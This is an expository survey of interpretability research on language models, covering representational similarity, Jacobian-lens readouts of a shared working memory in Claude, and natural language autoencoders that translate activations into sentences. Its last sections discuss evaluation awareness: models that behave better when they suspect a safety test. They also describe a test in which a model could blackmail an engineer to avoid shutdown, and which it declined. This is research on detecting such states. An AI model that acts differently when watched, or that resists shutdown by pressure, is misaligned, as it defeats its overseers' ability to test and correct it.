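Measures of representational similarity can disagree. Two networks might both put "dog" beside "wolf", "car" beside "lorry" and "rose" beside "tulip", but one might put the animals near the flowers and the other might put them near the vehicles. A nearest-neighbour measure would give a perfect score, because each word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, while RSA and CKA would give a lower one because the layouts differ.

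### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models by which images each one represented as most similar, and found that models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak models did. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as most similar belonged to images that a vision model also represented as most similar.

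They offer several reasons why this might happen. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. Certain learners then arrive at the same table of dot products from either source. Apart from a constant, the entry for two observations a and b is

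log(P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)))

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Real captions leave things out, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". As one would then expect, more detailed captions gave better agreement.

The agreement is real but modest. The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

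Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with their width relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and repeated the entire comparison many times. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could easily produce.

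Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With 1,024 pairs of images and captions, unrelated models would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours, so even a score of 0.16 is far above chance. But the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

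Later papers mostly try to explain what the remaining agreement between models means. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to researchers' different criteria for agreement, and arranges those criteria in a single mathematical structure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what models are converging to, and that the result depends on the test inputs as well as the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that a similar structure in two models is not enough to show what either represents, much as the relations between colours could not distinguish the true colours from a rotated set with the same relations.

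Rotating one network's activation space also changes none of these scores, so even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't show which directions, if any, are the units. Finding the same unit in separate networks would be more direct evidence, and Huh and colleagues cite a study that found neurons responding to the same patterns across a range of vision models. These neurons are good candidates for units that don't depend on the tool used to find them, but they don't show that the rest of the network divides up in the same way.

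### Simple features take up more room

Similarity scores can also miss much of what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no properties of its input. One was easy, because a linear calculation could find it, and the other was hard. The network got both right on every new example, and its last step read both out linearly. Yet in the layer before that step, the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one about 5%.

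Any method that treats variation as a sign of importance will therefore favour the easy property. In an RSA comparison, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks. This is partly because networks learn easy properties first, and teaching the hard one first narrowed the gap. Hard properties can also be computed in more ways, which can produce quite different patterns in the activations.

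Sparse autoencoders probably have the same bias, since they are trained to reduce squared error, and representing a property behind 5% of the variation reduces it only slightly. Two autoencoders could agree on every prominent feature and both miss one that the model depends on. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found that the imbalance also affects which features a model uses when it goes on to learn another task.

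### The same picture from different networks

Even if each network had one correct division, networks that behave identically might not share it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs the point's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour for every possible input. Each hidden neuron also produces its own picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds the final one.

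Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. One came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent. The bred network came close to what they call a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each regularity in the picture and little interference between mechanisms. The trained network had a *fractured entangled representation*, which split what should have been one concept into disconnected pieces and mixed up things that should have been independent. When the researchers varied single weights, the bred network was much better at producing meaningful variations on its picture.

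The skull experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that behaviour fixes internal organisation. It is much weaker evidence that large language models are fractured, which Kumar and colleagues present as a hypothesis. A language model has to handle far more than one picture, which, by Huh and colleagues' argument, should leave fewer ways to succeed. Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that details of design and training matter too. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) follows up the skull experiment by adding a term to the training objective that encourages regular patterns like those in the bred networks.

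### What would settle the question

A good test of whether there is one correct division would compare methods with different assumptions on the same layer, such as training a sparse autoencoder, examining individual neurons and searching for curved shapes in the activations. Repeating one method with new random starts can't settle the question, because every run shares that method's assumptions. For each unit the methods found, researchers would predict in advance how removing or strengthening it would change the model's output on new inputs. If several methods found the same unit and the predicted effects occurred, that would be strong evidence that the network itself uses it. The same procedure should find few such units in a random network.

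The comparison would also need deliberately wrong divisions. Researchers could take two features, rotate their axes by 45 degrees within the plane they span, and write equally careful predictions for the new axes. If predictions based on the original axes matched the results of interventions better, those axes would be more than a convenient choice. If both sets of predictions did equally well, the plane would be the unit, and the choice of axes within it would be a product of the tool used to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the answer will vary by feature, because the network fixes many directions individually but fixes others only as part of a larger subspace.

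Testing predictions about interventions might still not settle whether to divide activations into "dog" or a list of breeds. Removing "dog" should affect every breed, removing one breed should affect only that breed, and both predictions could be right. Paulo and Belrose expect useful categories to divide into further categories in this way. Someone who believes in one correct explanation could accept that, since a broad division and a finer one can both be true if the finer one fits inside the broad one. Two different sets of axes for the same plane don't fit together like that, so if both predicted the effects of interventions equally well, that would be stronger evidence against a single correct division into directions.

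## Which representations a model reasons with

A language model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" probably works out that the animal is a spider and then recalls how many legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A complete list of the features in the model's activations might include one for spiders, along with many others for grammar, punctuation and line length, but it wouldn't show which of them the model used to reach "8".

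In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's Claude models reason with a small set of representations that serves as a shared working memory. Each representation corresponds to a word the model could say, and many parts of the model can read it. Most of the activation lies outside this set and supports more routine work.

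### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The *logit lens* applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This step gives every token a score, called a logit. The scores show which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not" at lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

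The logit lens works poorly in early layers because later layers change the format of information as well as adding to it. An early layer might store "spider" along a direction that differs from the vector the model uses to score that word. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring how a change in an early activation would affect the output.

A *Jacobian* is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each output of a calculation changes, per unit, when each input changes by a tiny amount. For the J-lens, the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for a thousand passages of text and averaged them over passages and positions:

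J = average of ∂(final stream at t′)/∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t), with t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and let the model score the result as usual:

readout = softmax(W norm(Jh))

Here W contains a learned vector for each token, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before scoring, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of h with a fixed direction, the token's row in WJ. The method therefore provides a direction for every token in the vocabulary without labelled examples.

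Averaging across passages can cancel effects that depend on context. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. In one passage, raising the first coordinate by one unit adds 2 to the score of "spider", and raising the second adds 3. In another passage, the effects are 2 and −3. The average is (2, 0). The second coordinate matters in both passages, but its effects cancel, so the average keeps the direction that tends to make the model say "spider" in any context. A model with a high reading along that direction is disposed to say the word, now or later, even if it never does.

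On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears in the J-lens output at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

An older method, the *tuned lens*, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the J-lens at every depth, but it tends to miss intermediate steps. On one question with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He says that a map trained to predict the output also learns the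 conclusions that usually follow from a thought, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further reasoning.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Finding "spider" in a readout doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two concepts in the activation and left the rest alone. The formula is

c = V⁺h, new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

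The columns of V are the J-lens directions for the two words. Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the amounts of the two directions that together best fit h, and σ swaps these amounts.

For example, let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation be (2.3, 0.4, 5). The first two coordinates equal 2 times "spider" plus 0.5 times "ant". Swapping those amounts gives 0.5 times "spider" plus 2 times "ant", so the new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third coordinate stays the same because neither direction involves it. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction would give the wrong amounts, 2.3 and 1.7 instead of 2 and 0.5, because the two directions aren't perpendicular.

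When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position in the question about legs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". The method also worked on a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended its next line with "the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the model began writing that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme.

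In a larger test of 50 two-step questions, the researchers replaced the unstated step with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the unstated animal took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the animal swap worked only because the "ant" direction partly overlaps with the direction for "6", and so added some of the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth.

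The order of the readouts also fits step-by-step calculation. When the J-lens was applied to Opus 4.5 on "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", 21 appeared first, 42 appeared about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 appeared only in the final layers.

### One concept, many questions

If different parts of a model share one representation of France, editing it once should change the answers to many questions about France. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in the model's representations, using the same edit for prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model's answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

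This was one of the cleaner cases. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised the count to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Most failures occurred when the original concept had only a weak J-lens reading before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the shared memory, or it may represent them in the shared memory along directions that don't match the number words. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows that some concepts are widely shared but not that most are.

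### A small part with a large effect

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough J-lens directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive strengths. It is not a separate region or a set of dedicated neurons. An activation's J-space part is the closest such combination to it, and these parts account for at most about 10% of the variation in activations.

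To test whether the J-space part of a representation has a special role, the researchers needed representations found without the J-lens. For one test, they recorded the model's activation after prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector typically held only 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to change its choice by swapping either the J-space part or the remainder.

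A second test used two-step questions. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unstated concept in different ways, and split the result in the same manner. Its J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance. These are the success rates for both tests:

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
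| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap counted as a success in the naming test if the new item was among the model's top five choices, but in the reasoning test only if the new answer was its top choice.

The naming result is partly expected, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The researchers also scaled the edits to the same size, so the 59% and 5% figures compare the two parts at equal strength rather than at their natural sizes. The result for two-step questions is better evidence about reasoning, because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that the model will use "spider" to look up a number of legs. On those questions the remainder had a considerable effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers held the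 concept's J-space values fixed. The remainder evidently worked mainly by altering the J-space in later layers.

### Information that is present but unused

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. The effect depended on the task:

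| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | yes | yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. The model still detected it, although the swap had changed the J-space's representation of the surrounding language to French.

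The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks, even though the model evidently relied on some other representation of the language when it continued the passage. A J-lens readout, like a probe, can't show that the model is using a concept for the task at hand.

### Information that is used without entering the J-space

The opposite can also happen, as with the character count that a model uses to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. Replacing every count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line.

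When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the passage. The model answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write one. The replacement changed its answer from "F", for forty, to "S", for sixty.

Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. It evidently keeps the count in one form for breaking lines and puts it into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues haven't found the mechanism that does this.

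They describe line-breaking and continuing a text as "automatic", and answering questions about the count or the language as "flexible". The distinction is clear in these cases, but they have no general way to tell in advance which kind a new task is. They suggest one could define a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. But this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so testing it requires some other way to classify tasks.

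### Removing the J-space

To see what the J-space contributes in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, with wider bands giving heavier ablation. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that they would not simply delete the answer.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, they stayed fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

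The researchers also tried the ablation on fourteen tasks. It had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging grammar or finding answers in a passage. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

These groups also differ in how the model has to answer. Most of the tasks on which performance held up let the model choose from a few options or copy from the prompt, while those on which it fell required the model to produce an answer itself. Performance fell even on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. The ablation may therefore make it harder for the model to produce any answer that the prompt doesn't supply, whether or not it takes several steps to reach.

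A better comparison used the same school mathematics problems throughout and changed only how the model answered them. The ablation did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. This supports the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that can write them down needs to store fewer of them internally.

### How closely the lens matches the model

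A model's concepts need not match its vocabulary exactly. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows only fragments such as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging activations from just before the model would say a given word, then adjusting for what those activations share with the ones for other words. With this *template lens*, they could read "blackmail" as a whole. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

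A list of words also leaves out how concepts relate to each other. A readout could contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the legs belong to the spider. Methods that translate activations into full sentences can express such relations, but with a greater risk of producing false details.

Nanda still finds the evidence for a working memory convincing, and regards the J-lens as a useful approximation to it. For example, when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about Jordan before it is clear which will matter. A standard direction for "basketball" lets later parts of the model use that fact in different ways. The model often uses it to output the word, so a lens based on future words should find roughly the right direction. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers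 edit activations than when they only read them.

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an Alibaba model with public weights. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded. Swapping the item the model had chosen to name had a weak effect in the expected direction, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step questions, swapping the unstated step had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better.

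The result for two-step questions has another possible explanation. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and arrive at Paris without identifying France as a separate step. Nanda thinks this happened in Qwen because the questions were too easy, but rejects the explanation for Claude because swapping the unstated step took effect earlier than swapping the answer. The failed tests may reflect a weaker model or mistakes in the replication. Even so, Nanda's results are stronger evidence that Qwen has shared, readable concepts than that it reasons with them one step at a time.

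Many Chinese tokens express a whole phrase, and tokens for "what does it mean" appeared in the readouts when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, such as puns. Steering against those tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. Nanda describes this result as preliminary, but it suggests that a lens with a richer vocabulary could detect what a model is doing with a sentence as well as what the sentence is about.

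In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the *J++ lens*, a version of the J-lens designed to handle positions in a text that give very noisy Jacobians. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious words. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly. In their preliminary tests, it found the unstated steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

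### Comparison with a global workspace

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel, mostly without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of these systems. People can then report the information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

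Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude had some control over its J-space. Telling Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting made "orange" appear in the readouts. A concept appeared most often when Claude was told to think about it, less often when Claude was told to ignore it, and least often when the instructions didn't mention it.

The researchers also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. In the middle layers, MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small group of attention heads carried J-space content between positions particularly well. When the researchers disabled 1% of the heads in those layers, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%.

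Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of the theory, call the work a landmark in consciousness research. In the same commentary, they also point out several differences from the brain.

The J-space holds about 25 active directions at once, compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, though several directions can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. But after it had read a few animal names, nearly all the animals on an 80-word list were present, including those it had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category "animals" rather than remembered 80 items.

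In the brain, information near the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade, a pattern called ignition. To look for this in Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in different proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions fairly smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activation settled close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the whole activation switched almost as quickly as the J-space part, so the result is weak evidence that entering the J-space determines which country the activation settles near. Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition not yet fully demonstrated in the model.

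Signals in the brain loop back to earlier areas, and this recurrence can sustain a thought. In an ordinary transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a long series of layers may partly substitute for recurrence, as may feeding the model's earlier output back in as input.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some representations in Claude are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. One group might be available because it is useful for arithmetic and another because it is useful for creative writing, with little connection between them. The J-lens would find both, since both affect future words. Because it selects influential directions, their widespread effects don't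 show that they share one mechanism. No one has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate specialised systems for a workspace to connect.

Evidence that one shared mechanism controls which concepts enter the J-space would answer much of this objection. The attention heads that carry J-space content may offer some initial evidence, but Butlin and colleagues consider it inconclusive because averages over many directions could hide heads that each carry only part of that content.

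Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that none of its findings settle whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues consider them the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internal workings of language models, but remain highly uncertain, partly because having information available for reasoning may not be enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache think there may be no further question about experience once scientists understand in detail how such information is processed.

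### Models that reuse their layers

Some transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so recurrence can be studied directly in them. Wang and Reid (2026) examined two of these models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Huginn runs a core of four layers up to a chosen number of times, which was sixteen in this study. They treated each repetition as a separate set of layers so they could calculate Jacobians in the usual way.

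Both models had readable concepts that affected their answers, but the models maintained these concepts differently. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of each loop to be usable for predicting the next token. When Ouro was asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", "Italy" was in its activations in the second and third loops, but the lens could not trace the concept from one loop to the next. Ouro apparently recomputes the concept in each loop, so an edit lasts only if the researchers repeat it in every remaining loop.

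In Huginn, a concept stayed readable through all sixteen repetitions. Huginn receives the original input again at every repetition, so it could have been either remembering the concept or recomputing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the input partway through, as late as the twelfth repetition, the answer changed to suit the new input in all 30 tests. They conclude that Huginn keeps recomputing the concept from its input and retains it for only about two repetitions once that input is gone.

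A model that can use a concept may not be able to report one injected from outside. Claude could do both, but Huginn showed only the first ability. When researchers redirected concepts that Huginn had computed itself, its words changed accordingly 98% of the time. In 97 attempts, it never reported a concept they had injected, while Ouro sometimes did.

A looped model can evidently develop something like a workspace, but looping doesn't guarantee that the model will sustain a thought as the brain is supposed to. Ouro and Huginn both seem to rebuild their concepts rather than keep them. Huginn was also poor at reasoning in steps, and swapping the unstated concept in two-step questions worked in only 5 of 90 trials.

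## Translating activations into sentences

Neither the words in a J-lens readout nor the labels of a sparse autoencoder's features show how concepts fit together. The autoencoder also has a fixed set of features, so it is easy to miss an idea for which it learned no feature. Several methods therefore use a language model to describe activations in full sentences.

### Asking a model about an activation

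The simplest method, a 2024 form of patching called Patchscopes, takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another run whose prompt asks for an explanation (jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*). A researcher might insert it at the blank in "In plain words, ___ means". The model then continues the text as though it had computed the activation there.

One way to translate an activation into a sentence is to put it into an unmodified copy of the model in place of a word's input vector. This needs no training, but models are not very good at it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried this with activations from a middle layer in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The copy wrote nonsense because it had never encountered such a vector in that position.

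An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains how it works. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the second layer, the residual stream at the placeholder is some vector r. The program rescales the activation h to the same length as r and adds it:

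new r = r + ‖r‖h/‖h‖

The remaining layers process the result, and the oracle writes its answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles trained on varied tasks matched or outperformed the best earlier methods on auditing tests.

The training tasks all have known answers. They cover hidden instructions given to the model, yes-or-no classifications, and the words just before or after the activation. Researchers can't write a training example for "Does the model suspect that this is a test?" because nobody knows the right answer, so an oracle has to answer it by generalising from tasks that may be quite different.

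The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on one narrow set of questions, and simple wording changes shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an invented reason involving memorable brand names.

A forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports mixed results. An oracle predicted neighbouring words in a model's reasoning better than a language model that saw the same tokens, so it did extract some information from the activations. But it scored only 0.55 at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

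### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) in May 2026 to avoid the need for known answers. An NLA turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Training rewards the NLA for making the new activation close to the original.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages describing it. The *reconstructor* contains only the model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its last activation into an estimate, ĥ. Training minimises

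average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

with every activation first scaled to length 1. To report how well this works, researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

Training begins with a *warm start*. Researchers cut off text passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude sees only the text, so its replies are summaries of the text with guesses about what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. At this stage the NLA explains 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

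The second stage trains both models without summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the verbalizer because gradients can't pass through its choice of words, but it can train the reconstructor, which improves at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

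The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, the descriptions sometimes turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

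NLAs take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing a description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see how the change affects the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two sets of activations to steer the model at the line break.

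With strong enough steering, the lines stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the smaller Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had found the plan.

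A vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. Odd answers were more common than after steering with a random vector.

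Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a change that affects the model in a way that matches the sentence, but it is weaker evidence that the original sentence was true.

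### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case the reply was in Russian. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

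The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, in which the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Each time, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to represent the user as someone whose real language was not English.

This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The case is a good argument for using NLAs to generate hypotheses. Nobody had thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian, so a method that requires researchers to start with a question would probably not have revealed it. However, the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from the training data.

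### Signs that a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined without writing anything about a test, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

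To measure this *evaluation awareness*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and the paper give these figures:

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
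| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The two Claude Code transcripts turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from representing a test also moved the measure in the expected direction.

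Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it might represent artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. The steering results make format alone a less likely explanation, because the prompts stayed the same and the steering vectors came from comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with one that didn't. But adding a vector for "testing" might make the NLA mention tests without making the model believe it was being tested.

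The percentages are useful only for comparison. With 50 descriptions per transcript, one false alarm per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the model's responses more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant part of a long response.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

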